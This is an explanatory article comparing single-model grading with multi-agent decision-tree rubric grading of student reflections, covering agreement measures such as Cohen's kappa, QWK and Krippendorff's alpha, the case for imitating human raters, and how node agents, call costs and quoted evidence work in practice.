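# Grading with several language-model agents, each checking one node of a decision-tree rubric, compared with grading by a single model

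## Rubrics, language-model graders and measures of agreement

Teachers and researchers increasingly use large language models to score written work. In the simplest arrangement, one model might read a student's short reflection on a lecture and score it from 0 to 3 using a description of each level. A *decision-tree rubric* replaces that single judgment with yes/no questions in a fixed order, where each answer leads either to another question or to a final score. Each question can then go to a separate agent, and the path through the tree gives the score. *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent LLM Strategies for Automated Student Reflection Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements on reflections from a Japanese university course. Both start from a rubric, and both are usually tested by how well their scores agree with human scores.

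### Rubrics

A rubric is a written scoring guide that lists the criteria a grader should look for and describes work at each level. Moskal (2000), in *Scoring Rubrics*, explains that without a rubric, one reader of an essay may focus mostly on the sentences and another on whether the argument persuades, so they will give different scores even though neither has made a mistake. Shared descriptions make independent readers more likely to reach the same score, which Moskal calls rater reliability. "Calculations contain no errors" is a better description than "calculations are good", because the second leaves the reader to decide what good means. Moskal also advises against adding levels that readers cannot meaningfully tell apart.

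Li and colleagues scored reflections on four levels, from 0 to 3. A reflection earns a 3 if it is specific and highly detailed, and a 2 if it goes beyond broad statements of concepts but lacks depth or specifics. It earns a 1 if it gives only broad concepts with little or no explanation, and a 0 if it is blank or unrelated to the course. These descriptions only partly meet Moskal's standard, because graders must still judge what counts as "highly detailed" or as "depth".

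In *holistic* scoring, the grader weighs everything together and gives one score on one scale. In *analytic* scoring, the grader scores each criterion on its own scale, so an essay might earn a 3 for grammar and a 1 for persuasiveness. Analytic scores show students where their work is weak. Where the criteria overlap, though, Moskal thinks a holistic rubric may be the better choice. With an analytic rubric, a single mistake could then lower several scores and penalize the student more than intended. If the teacher wants a single grade, someone also has to choose a rule for combining the scores, such as a weighted sum.

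A decision-tree rubric falls between analytic and holistic scoring. The grader answers one question at a time, as in analytic scoring, but assigns a single overall level. The questions most resemble items on a checklist, which Moskal recommends when the only aim is to find out whether a piece of work meets specific criteria. The rubric's designer has to establish whether "how deep is this reflection?" can be broken into questions of that sort.

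### Language models as graders

Using a language model as a grader means sending it a text and scoring instructions and taking its reply as the score. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the practice, describes three common forms: the model scores one text at a time, picks the better of two, or works through a checklist of detailed criteria. Developers use all three to evaluate the output of other language models, especially on open-ended tasks with no answer key. Much of the method for grading students comes from that work, as do some of the concerns, such as that model graders tend to favour long answers and phrasing that resembles their own.

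A model can judge every criterion of an analytic rubric in a single call (*joint evaluation*) or each criterion in a separate call (*separate evaluation*), where a call is one request with its own instructions and reply. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for rubric grading that makes a separate call for each criterion to guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion affects the scores for the others.

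A *node agent* is a call to a language model with instructions to answer the question at one point, or node, of the decision tree. In much current writing, "agent" means a system that uses tools, keeps a memory and carries out long tasks. Yu describes graders built that way, as well as panels of agents in which a critic attacks a proposed score and a defender answers. Node agents need none of this. They are usually all the same model, and differ only in the question they are given. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for both the single grader and the node agents. Because such agents share their training and presumably many of their blind spots, their judgments are not independent in the way that those of three teachers are.

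In *zero-shot* prompting, the model gets only the criteria and the text to grade. In *few-shot* prompting, the prompt also includes a few texts that have already been scored, but the model itself does not change. Li and colleagues gave their single grader one scored reflection for each of the four levels, and gave each node agent example reflections with the correct yes or no for its own node. The single grader therefore sees how a reflection scored 2 differs from one scored 3, while a node agent sees only what separates a yes from a no on one question. Rao and Callison-Burch balance the verdicts among their examples, because a model shown four passes and one fail may infer that most work passes.

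### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is *exact match*, the share of items on which the model's score equals the human's. It is easy to interpret, but it can be inflated when one score is common. If a teacher gives seven out of ten reflections a 2, a program that gives every reflection a 2 reaches 70% without reading any of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $P_o$ be the observed share of exact matches and $P_e$ the share that would arise by chance if each rater kept the same overall mix of scores but handed them out without regard to the work. Then

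$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. The program that always prints "2" has a kappa of 0 because its $P_o$ and $P_e$ are both 0.7.

Neither measure takes account of how far off a wrong score is. *Mean absolute error* does so in the plainest way. If $h_n$ is the human score for item $n$, $m_n$ the model's score and $N$ the number of items, it is the average distance between the two:

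$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |m_n - h_n|.$$

Lower is better, and the unit is points on the scale. There is no correction for chance.

*Quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK, combines a correction for chance with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. It is the standard measure in automated essay scoring. In the form given in *DSBench* (2024), a set of data-science tasks that includes an essay-scoring contest, it is

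$$w_{uv} = \left(\frac{u-v}{K-1}\right)^2, \qquad \text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{u,v} O_{uv}\,w_{uv}}{\sum_{u,v} E_{uv}\,w_{uv}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of score levels and $O_{uv}$ is the number of items to which the human gave $u$ and the model gave $v$. $E_{uv}$ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were independent, which is the human's count of $u$s times the model's count of $v$s, divided by $N$. (Some papers weight agreement instead of disagreement, using one minus the weights used here, which gives the same result.) On a scale from 0 to 3, a one-point miss has weight 1/9, a two-point miss 4/9, and a three-point miss 1, so one three-point miss counts as much as nine one-point misses.

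Which of two graders looks better can depend on the measure used. In this invented example, a human and two model graders score ten reflections.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Grader A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Grader B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Grader A matches the human's score on eight items but is far off on two others. It gives top marks to a reflection the human thought worthless and zero to one the human rated among the best. Grader B matches the human's score on only six items but is never off by more than one point.

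The QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared misses to the sum expected by chance. The constant $(K-1)^2$ cancels in this ratio. The squared misses sum to 9 + 9 = 18 for A and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for B. The chance term comes from pairing each of the ten human scores with each of the grader's ten scores. The squared distances over those hundred pairs sum to 210, and dividing by ten gives 21. This figure is the same for both graders because each gives two 0s, three 1s, three 2s and two 3s, as the human does. So A's QWK is 1 − 18/21 and B's is 1 − 4/21.

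| | Exact match | Cohen's kappa | Mean absolute error | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 80% | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Grader B | 60% | 0.46 | 0.4 | 0.81 |

A is well ahead of B on exact match and plain kappa, but B is ahead on the two measures that take distance into account. Which ranking is right depends on what the scores are for. A would serve a teacher badly if the scores were used to find struggling students, because it misses one student in trouble and wrongly flags another. Someone who checks every low score by hand might mind less. The adjacent agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters differ by no more than a set number of points, is an easy-to-compute supplement that *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports alongside QWK. With the limit at one point, A gets 80% and B gets 100%.

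Kappa, weighted or not, compares two raters. For three or more, researchers often turn to Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the scores that different raters gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had assigned those scores. In full,

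$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c,k} n_c\,n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}.$$

The count $o_{ck}$ is the number of times scores $c$ and $k$ are given to the same item, with each pair entered in both orders and scaled down when an item has more than two raters. The count $n_c$ is how often $c$ occurs overall, and $n$ is the total number of scores that can be paired with another score for the same item. Alpha can be computed when scores are missing, since an item that only one rater scored is left out. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers make ten yes/no judgments and agree on six, but alpha is 0.095, barely above chance.

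The analyst chooses the term $\delta^2_{ck}$, which sets the penalty for confusing $c$ with $k$. Nominal alpha penalizes every mismatch equally, interval alpha uses the squared distance, as QWK does, and ordinal alpha uses ranks. In the ten-item example, Grader A has a higher nominal alpha than Grader B (0.74 against 0.49) but a lower interval alpha (0.19 against 0.82). Li and colleagues used alpha to check that their three human evaluators agreed, but do not state which version they computed. A common convention in the social sciences is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

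### Where the chance-corrected measures mislead

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a common rule of thumb for kappa, under which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Essay-scoring researchers often require a QWK of at least 0.70 before they accept a system. These cut-offs are conventions, and a score can cross them for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the grading.

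Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends partly on the range of scores, so a QWK from a four-level reflection scale is hard to compare with one from a thirty-point essay scale. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) gives an example with three essays. One rater scores them 1, 2 and 3, the other scores them 2, 1 and 3, and QWK is 0.50. If both raters instead give the last essay a 4, QWK rises to 0.78. The raters disagree by the same amount as before, but the disagreement expected by chance is larger.

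Lopsided scores cause another problem, known as the kappa paradox. Doewes and colleagues construct an example in which two raters score a thousand essays, give nearly all of them a 9, and disagree on only four, yet QWK is about 0.49. When almost every essay gets the same score, the agreement expected by chance is nearly perfect, so even a few disagreements lower QWK sharply. QWK also depends on where the most common score falls on the scale. In another constructed table, Doewes and colleagues swap two counts of correct scores, so that most of the agreement moves from a middle score to one at the end of the scale. QWK rises from 0.60 to 0.86, although the number of correct scores stays the same.

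*Beyond Holistic Scores* also criticizes QWK for using a fixed quadratic penalty, whatever the rubric's levels mean. On the reflection scale, a 0 means the student wrote nothing relevant. Many teachers would think confusing a 0 with a 1 is worse than confusing a 2 with a 3, but QWK penalizes both equally.

Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) recommend variants of another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*. AC2 estimates chance agreement with a different formula, which tends to be steadier when some scores are much more common than others, according to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among agreement measures. Few grading studies report AC2 so far. Doewes and colleagues advise looking at the full table of human scores against model scores, from which a reader can calculate any of these measures.

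In a decision tree, the kappa paradox is strongest at individual nodes, where the only answers are yes and no. Suppose a node agent and a human agree on 180 of 200 reflections. If the agreed answers split evenly between yes and no, Cohen's kappa is 0.80. If 170 of them are yes and 10 are no, with the disagreements evenly divided, kappa is 0.44. A question near the top of a tree that nearly every student passes, such as whether the reflection has anything to do with the course, therefore tends to have a low kappa even when the agent almost always answers it correctly.

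## Decision-tree rubrics and the case for grading as a human rater does

A four-level rubric has three boundaries, and a yes/no question can mark each one. Li and colleagues took their level descriptions and a matching decision tree from Menekse, Stump, Krause and Chi, who studied engineering students' daily reflections in 2011. The tree below is an illustration based on the four descriptions, not a copy of the published flowchart.

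| Node | Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the reflection say anything about the course content? | Score 0 (none) | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | Does it explain any of the concepts it mentions? | Score 1 (vague) | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | Is the explanation specific and detailed? | Score 2 (general) | Score 3 (specific) |

Suppose the lecture was about searching a list. A student who writes only "we learned binary search" passes node 1, fails node 2 and gets a 1. Another adds that binary search keeps cutting a sorted list in half, a thin explanation that probably gets a 2. A third gets a 3 for working out that a thousand names need about ten comparisons and seeing that her own program failed because she never sorted the list.

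Even a tree this small requires decisions that the level descriptions leave open. The description of a 3 mentions detail, understanding and engagement together. Node 3 keeps only the detail, so a long, precise answer based on a misunderstanding would earn full marks. Adding "and correct" would fix this, but then the node would contain two questions.

The order of the questions matters too. The tree assumes that a specific reflection also explains something, which is not always true. *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) includes a reflection with the top score for specificity that reads, in full, "Writing the problem statement." It would stop at node 2 of the illustrative tree with a 1. Neither score is a mistake, because the assignments differed. That student had to say what was most interesting in class, which a short phrase can answer completely,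 while Li and colleagues' students had to explain the main concepts in their own words.

Researchers have changed the rubric from study to study. Anwar, Menekse and colleagues (2018), in *Work in Progress*, scored reflections with a revised version of the flowchart. Elaraby and Litman use a 1-to-4 scale based on a decision tree that Luo and Litman published in 2016. "Vague" is the lowest level on that scale and covers answers such as "nothing was confusing", while for Li and colleagues it is the second-lowest. Elaraby and Litman's scale also has a level for remarks about homework or exams, which Li and colleagues would presumably score 0 as unrelated to the content. The same label may therefore describe different reflections in different studies.

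People who score with rubrics from this family agree fairly well. In *Unique Contributions of Individual Reflections and Teamwork on Engineering Students’ Academic Performance* (Anwar and Menekse, 2020), two raters reached a kappa of 0.617 on reflections about confusing points and 0.652 on reflections about interesting ones. For *ReflectSumm* (2024), a collection of reflections from science and engineering courses, four trained college students reached an average pairwise QWK of 0.668. Li and colleagues' three evaluators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. We can't rank the studies by these numbers because they are different measures. They also aren't evidence that the tree helped, because none comes from a comparison with raters who had only the level descriptions. Li and colleagues' evaluators used both the tree and the level descriptions.

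### Earlier trees in human assessment

Language testers were building scales from yes/no questions in the 1990s. Upshur and Turner (1995), in *Constructing Rating Scales for Second Language Tests*, objected to the usual scales, which describe each level by several features. Real performances often show some features of one level and some of the next, and raters must set their own thresholds for relative words such as "few" and "some".

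In their alternative, a group of teachers sorts a sample of actual performances into a better half and a weaker half, and agrees on a simple question that separates the two. They then do the same within each half. The first question therefore falls in the middle of the scale, whereas node 1 in the illustration only removes the lowest level. With four levels, a rater using this kind of scale answers two questions about every performance, compared with one to three in the illustrative tree. A drawback is that the questions come from performances on one task, so a different task may need new ones.

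A much larger example from medicine is RoB 2, a tool from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Reviewers use it to judge how far the design and conduct of a randomized trial could have biased its results. As *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes, they answer up to 22 "signalling questions" in five domains: how the trial assigned patients to treatments, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they selected which result to report. One question is whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information.

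A flowchart for each domain turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, and further rules combine the five ratings into one for the trial. Reviewers can overrule the flowchart's rating. Some answers make later questions unnecessary, so Chintalapati and colleagues' experts answered about 18 questions for each trial report they assessed by hand.

RoB 2 was meant to standardize these judgments. It replaced an older tool in which a formal evaluation had found weaknesses, and it added questions about sources of bias that researchers had identified since. Agreement is still modest. When two annotators independently assessed the same 20 trial reports, their kappa on the signalling questions was 0.40. Both worked with answers suggested by a language model, which may have raised their agreement. Chintalapati and colleagues cite earlier work by Minozzi and colleagues in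 which experienced raters without such help reached only slight to moderate agreement. Reviewers read ambiguous reports differently and have different thresholds for calling something a risk. Those thresholds still differ when the judgment is split into 22 parts, and language models often disagree with the experts on the same questions.

### Three claims in the argument from imitation

Li and colleagues say that sending each node to its own agent "mimics human evaluators who systematically follow the rubric". Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue for the same idea at more length in *AutoSCORE*, though their system has no tree. One agent records the parts of a student's response that bear on the rubric, and a second agent uses both that record and the response to give the score. They describe grading as a path from the task to the score, with a series of checkpoints that a human rater passes.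 They state as an assumption that if a model has to pass the same checkpoints, its path should overlap more with the rater's and its scores should be more accurate.

The argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: following a rater's steps leads to the rater's scores, several small questions are easier to answer than one large one, and the path through the tree explains the score.

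The claim about steps and scores is partly true by construction in a tree with fixed routing, because two graders who give the same answer at every node must end at the same score. Whether a model will answer the nodes as a human would is still an open question. If the same model matches human scores no better with the tree than with the level descriptions, the steps are not helping, and Li and colleagues' own results on this are mixed. Even if the tree clearly did better, imitating human raters might not be the reason, because a tree with quite different questions that no human rater uses might do just as well.

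A model does not have to follow the rubric's steps to score much as human raters do. Elaraby and Litman trained DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, on 6,680 scored reflections without giving it a rubric. On new courses, its QWK against the human scores was 0.658, close to what the human annotators reached with one another. Three larger models that were given the rubric reached at most 0.624. The best of them did slightly worse when told to reason before scoring, with its QWK falling from 0.595 to 0.556 when it was given no examples. But the instruction was a general one to think critically, and it did not take the model through the rubric question by question. The larger models also had only seven or eight billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about what stronger models can do with a decision tree.

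Wang and colleagues offer a reason to think small questions are easier. When one prompt holds the rubric, the task and the response, a model may overlook some criteria and give too much weight to others. This is a good reason to split up a rubric with many separate criteria, but a weaker one for the reflection rubric, where all the questions concern roughly the same quality and there is little to overlook. "Is this detailed?" may also be as hard to answer as "How detailed is this?", at least for reflections near the boundary.

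A fair test would compare answers to the same yes/no question. Comparing a yes/no answer with a four-level score would be misleading, because the yes/no answer is easier to guess. A single grader's score already implies an answer at each node of the illustrative tree. For example, a 2 means yes at the first two nodes and no at the third. One could have the agent at node 2 judge every reflection and compare its answers with those implied by the single grader's scores. If the agent agrees with human raters no more often than the single grader does, after correcting for chance, the narrower question was not easier.

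The path through the tree adds information to the score only when more than one path leads to that score. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a student can earn a 2 on a science rubric either with a valid conclusion and one suggested improvement to the experiment, or with two improvements and no valid conclusion. Two students with the same score may therefore need different advice, and a record of the answers shows which advice each one needs. The illustrative reflection tree has only one path to each score, so a student who sees "yes, yes, no" learns nothing beyond what is in the description of a 2.

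A student who wants to know why the last answer was no must rely on the agent's stated reason, which may not be the real one. Editing the reflection would test that reason. If the agent says that a reflection lacks detail, adding relevant details should eventually change the answer, while adding the same number of empty words should not. Elaraby and Litman found that their models' explanations were generally faithful to the reflections and strongly influenced the scores. Misleading explanations could also make the scores worse, so an explanation can be a real cause of a score without being a good reason for it.

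### Do raters follow the steps?

This argument assumes that trained raters work through a rubric in order, but research on how people rate writing suggests a messier process. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test*, asked four experienced raters to think aloud as they scored texts by learners of English. The raters tried to stay close to the rating scale, but their first impressions of the texts influenced them heavily, and much of their work was reconciling the two. With enough training and guidance, their scores could still be consistent. Four raters are a small sample, and thinking aloud may change how people rate. The raters also used a scale that described levels on several criteria, and a decision tree might have held them to the steps more firmly.

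If raters of reflections behave in the same way, a chain of agents that each check one node imitates the written procedure more closely than it imitates the raters. A single model that judges the reflection as a whole may grade more like they do.

A grader can also match human scores without using the same criteria. In the data that Elaraby and Litman used, reflections with the top score average 30 words, those one level down average 15, and those below that level average 6. A grader that relied mostly on length would often agree with the human raters without judging specificity. It would misgrade unusual cases, such as the four-word reflection that earned the top score or the 135-word one that earned the lowest. Separate agents might not avoid this problem, since the agent at node 3 could also be relying on length.

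Wang and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025) for the claim that a model can reach the same score as a human in a different way. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu and colleagues asked language models to write out the rubrics behind their scores for students' science answers, and compared these with the rubrics human graders used. The rubrics differed noticeably, and the models often took shortcuts where human graders would expect reasoning. Giving the models good human-written analytic rubrics narrowed the gap and made the scores more accurate, which gives some support to the case for having models imitate human graders. But a rubric that a model writes on request may not be the one it used, so this is only indirect evidence of how the models scored the answers.

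A defender of the tree can accept most of this and still argue that a procedure may be worth following even if raters depart from it. Upshur and Turner were trying to change how raters judge, and RoB 2 was designed to do the same, so the fact that people don't naturally work that way is hardly an objection. A teacher facing a complaint about a grade may also prefer to point to three recorded answers rather than an overall impression.

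This seems right, but it makes agreement with human scores a less suitable test. If those scores rest partly on impressions, a tree may disagree with them where it applies the rubric more strictly, and exact match will count each of those cases as an error. A single grader that has seen a few scored examples may pick up the raters' habits and score higher as a result. To separate these possibilities, we need human raters' answers at every node, which RoB 2 reviewers routinely record. Li and colleagues compared only final scores, so when the tree and the raters disagree, we cannot tell whether an agent misjudged the reflection or a rater skipped a step.

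## How the agents work through the tree

When node agents grade a reflection, the language models only answer the questions. An ordinary program stores the tree, sends out each question, reads the reply and looks up what comes next. BioCypher's *Answer Templates*, a guide to writing automated tests for language models, describes the same division of labour, in which a model fills in a form and code then works out the result without calling the model again.

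### One reflection from input to score

A node agent needs at least the reflection and one question. Li and colleagues' zero-shot agents got little more than that, but other designers put much more into the prompt. *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models* (Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues, 2026) had models score two items of the BOSCC, a clinical scale that tracks changes in autistic children's social communication. The models worked from recordings of young children playing and talking with an examiner. Each item has its own decision tree, one with six two-way questions and the other with five.

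Their prompt for each question first describes the task and the two speakers, and instructs the model to judge only from the input. It then gives notes on how to read the transcript, followed by the question, definitions and exclusions, coding guidance, the two permitted answers, a fixed output format and finally the transcript itself. For node 1 of the reflection tree, the prompt also needs to name the course and, ideally, the week's topic, because otherwise an agent can only guess whether a reflection concerns the course.

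Prescott and colleagues asked for an answer and a reason in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read. Only the answer counted towards the score. For the illustrative reflection tree, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
tree = { 1: {no: score 0, yes: node 2},
         2: {no: score 1, yes: node 3},
         3: {no: score 2, yes: score 3} }

node = 1
repeat:
    reply  = call_model(question[node], examples[node], reflection)
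    answer = parse(reply)
    if answer is neither "yes" nor "no":
        ask once more, then pass the reflection to a person
    save node, answer and reason
    next = tree[node][answer]
    if next is a score: return it
    node = next
```

Suppose a student writes, "Binary search keeps cutting a sorted list in half until it finds the item." An invented run might go like this:

| Node | Agent's reply | What the program does |
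|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"reason": "Names a topic from the lecture", "answer": "yes"}` | Goes to node 2 |
| 2 | `{"reason": "Describes how the search proceeds", "answer": "yes"}` | Goes to node 3 |
| 3 | `{"reason": "Gives no example and does not say why the list must be sorted", "answer": "no"}` | Returns a score of 2 |

Parsing needs some care because a model may add text around the JSON, or answer "partly" when the prompt allows only yes and no. If the program treats every unreadable reply as a no, a formatting fault at node 1 gives the student a zero.

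In the procedure that Li and colleagues describe, each question goes to one agent, which hands over its answer, and no one revisits that answer. This is neither a debate, in which models read each other's arguments and may revise their answers, nor a vote, in which several models answer the same question and the majority wins. The literature is confusing on this point, because Li and colleagues write of agents "collaborating" and cite a paper on multi-agent debate as their framework, while Elaraby and Litman describe the same study as one of "voting".

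No agent can correct an earlier agent's answer. If the agent at node 3 detects that a reflection is about a different course, it still has to answer a yes-or-no question about detail. A designer could add a "question does not apply" answer that sends the reflection to a person.

### Order and cost

The program above asks the questions in order and stops at the first no. How many calls that takes depends on the mix of scores. Suppose 5% of reflections earn a 0, 25% a 1, 40% a 2 and 30% a 3, and the agents answer correctly. A 0 takes one call, a 1 takes two, and everything else takes three, so the average is

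$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.70 \times 3 = 2.65 \text{ calls}.$$

Stopping early therefore saves only about 12% of the calls needed to ask all three questions every time, because most reflections are good enough to reach the third question. These shares are invented, but real ones can give much the same result. Given the human scores for the 17,509 reflections in Elaraby and Litman's evaluation data, a three-question tree that separates the four score levels from the lowest up would also average 2.65 calls per reflection.

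Changing the order saves more:

| Order | Calls for a 0 | For a 1 | For a 2 | For a 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom level first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.65 |
| Top level first | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Middle split first, as in Upshur and Turner's scales | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| All three questions every time | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

Changing the order of the nodes would require changing the questions. If the program began with node 3 as written, a specific and detailed account of the cafeteria menu would get full marks, because no agent would have checked that it was about the course. Starting at the bottom takes more calls, but each question can then be written for reflections that have passed the earlier ones.

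A single grader needs one call per reflection. With the invented shares, the bottom-first tree would need about 14,000 calls for the 5,278 reflections that Li and colleagues collected, or about 2.65 per reflection. The price may rise by less than the number of calls, since a node's prompt can be much shorter than a full rubric. Repeating each question multiplies the number of calls again. Prescott and colleagues asked every question five times and took the majority answer, so asking all 11 questions about one six-minute segment takes 55 calls.

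Asking every question anyway lets the calls run at the same time, so the program waits for the slowest one instead of for up to three in a row. The results also contain more information. For example, a no at node 2 (nothing explained) contradicts a yes at node 3 (the explanation is detailed), so the program can flag the reflection for a person to read. Early stopping would miss this contradiction because node 3 would never run.

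Asking every question also makes it easier to test the agents. Prescott and colleagues tested each question on all the segments whose human-assigned path passed through it. With early stopping, only the segments that earlier agents let through reach a late question, so a strict agent near the top changes the sample used to test later agents. But human paths provide few test segments for some questions. The third question in one of the BOSCC trees came up on only 22 of 326 segments.

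Early stopping makes sense only where one path decides the score, and many trees of criteria do not work that way. In *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI agents that search the web, a judge assesses every criterion at the tips of the tree, and a program calculates the scores of the nodes above. In one step of the method in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), the path down the tree gives a model context for judging the last criterion, but the nodes along the way do not determine which branch to follow. Because these trees organize criteria, skipping a branch would leave part of the work ungraded.

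### Earlier answers and quoted evidence

A later agent can work from the reflection alone or also receive what earlier agents wrote. Prescott and colleagues kept their questions separate, so no prompt contained earlier answers or the evidence for them. Wang and colleagues instead passed the first agent's record to the scoring agent.

In the reflection tree, passing on only the earlier answers adds little. Node 3 can be reached only after a yes at both node 1 and node 2, so the designer could write "this reflection explains at least one concept from the course" into node 3's prompt in advance. An earlier agent can add its reasons or the passage it relied on. If the agent at node 2 passes on the explanation it found, the agent at node 3 can judge that passage and is less likely to count detail from an unrelated part of the text.

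One agent's bad reasoning may lead the next agent to a wrong answer. Elaraby and Litman tested how strongly a model relies on an explanation in its prompt. They took explanations that had accompanied correct scores, had GPT-4o rewrite each one to argue for a wrong score, and gave the rewritten versions to the original model. In a sample of 400, the model's new score was wrong 93% of the time. These explanations were written to mislead, and an earlier agent's ordinary mistake would presumably do less damage. Still, I would keep the agents separate unless a later question depends on something an earlier agent extracted.

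A grading system can also require agents to quote the text they grade. BioCypher's *Deep Judgment for Templates* describes an optional procedure in which a model extracts excerpts from a text, reasons about them, and then fills in the form. This catches cases where the model invents something that isn't in the text, but it adds model calls, and BioCypher considers it usually unnecessary for simple yes/no items.

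For short reflections, it takes less computation to ask for a quotation in the same reply and have the program check that the exact words appear in the reflection. This works better for a yes than for a no, because an agent cannot quote a detail that the student left out. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by prompting the judge for both quotations and a list of missing elements.

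That prompt also asks for the verdict before the quotations. Language models write from left to right, so unless the model reasons before replying, the quotations can only support a verdict it has already given. Putting the quotations first could let them affect the verdict.

Quotations help people find errors even if they do not prevent any. When Prescott and colleagues checked the evidence behind some wrong answers, they found that the speech-recognition software had turned a child's "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which the model then treated as an unusual way for the child to refer to themselves. Without the evidence, the mistake would have looked like poor judgment by the model.

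### Yes/no or graded answers

A node could also allow "partly", or a score from 1 to 5. The usual argument for yes/no is that models agree with people more often when those are the only options, and Sharma and colleagues report figures that seem to support this. They had three models judge reports written by AI research tools, one expert-written criterion at a time, and mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine experts provided the human verdicts on 303 reports.

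Sharma and colleagues used macro F1 to measure how well the model's grades matched the experts'. For each grade, F1 combines how often the experts agreed when the model gave that grade with how often the model agreed when the experts gave it. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the grades. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, a gain of roughly 0.2. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good work from bad.

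The gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sharma and colleagues derived the yes/no verdicts from the models' three-grade verdicts by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This removes every disagreement between those two grades and cannot create a new one. Merging two grades would raise the macro F1 even of a judge that guesses at random, from 0.33 to 0.50 if all three verdicts are equally common. Real verdicts are not equally common, so we cannot tell from this example how much of the gain comes from merging, but it could be a large part. A proper test would ask the models the yes/no question directly and correct for chance.

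A better argument for yes/no answers is that each answer has to lead to a single branch anyway. At node 3 the only possible scores are 2 and 3, so "partly" would have to lead to one of them. If the level in between matters, the designer can add another node. The main drawback of yes/no answers is that they hide doubt, since the record doesn't distinguish a borderline yes from an obvious one. A node could allow "probably yes", as RoB 2 does, and route it the same way as "yes".

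The wording of a question may matter as much as the number of answers. Agreement with the experts rose by one to four points when Sharma and colleagues included short examples in their criteria, but fell by 15 to 22 points when they had a language model add more detail. A designer who asks a model to improve the node questions should therefore check the new versions against human answers before using them.

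### One model or several

Li and colleagues used the same model at every node, which is simple and keeps the comparison with the single grader fair. The procedure also allows different models at different nodes, so a cheaper model could handle the easy questions and a stronger one the hard questions.

Some developers go further and argue that small questions make strong models unnecessary. Ip claims in *How I Built Deterministic LLM Evaluation Metrics for DeepEval* that splitting an evaluation into steps makes it easy even for weaker models, but gives no measurements. The BOSCC results are a reason for caution. Prescott and colleagues gave one question at a time to models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The best balanced accuracy (the share of correct results averaged over the possible outcomes, so that common ones do not dominate) was 37.9% on one item, where guessing would give 14.3%,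 and 26.3% on the other, where guessing would give 16.7%.

The study shows that a narrow question can still be too hard for a small model. It does not show that splitting the task was a mistake, because it had no single grader for comparison and automatic transcripts of four-year-olds are difficult material. Difficulty also varied within a tree. With speaker labels added to the transcript, Gemma 4 12B had a balanced accuracy of 84% on one question about verbal exchanges and 44% on another, below the 50% expected from guessing. A designer with a limited budget could spend it on questions like the second one.

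Using different models at different nodes makes the scores harder to keep consistent over time. Models may have different standards for "detailed", so replacing the model at node 3 could move some reflections between scores of 2 and 3 without affecting the other scores.

### A working implementation

DeepEval, an open-source framework for testing language-model applications, includes a grader of this kind called the DAG metric. DAG normally stands for directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Two paths can lead to the same node, which a tree doesn't allow, so a designer can reuse a question.

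At a *task node*, a model prepares material, for example by extracting a list of claims, and gives no score. At a *binary judgement node*, a model answers true or false. At a *non-binary judgement node*, a model chooses from a list of named answers. The designer attaches a *verdict* to every possible answer, and each verdict either ends the path with a whole-number score from 0 to 10 or leads to another node. The program divides the final score by ten.

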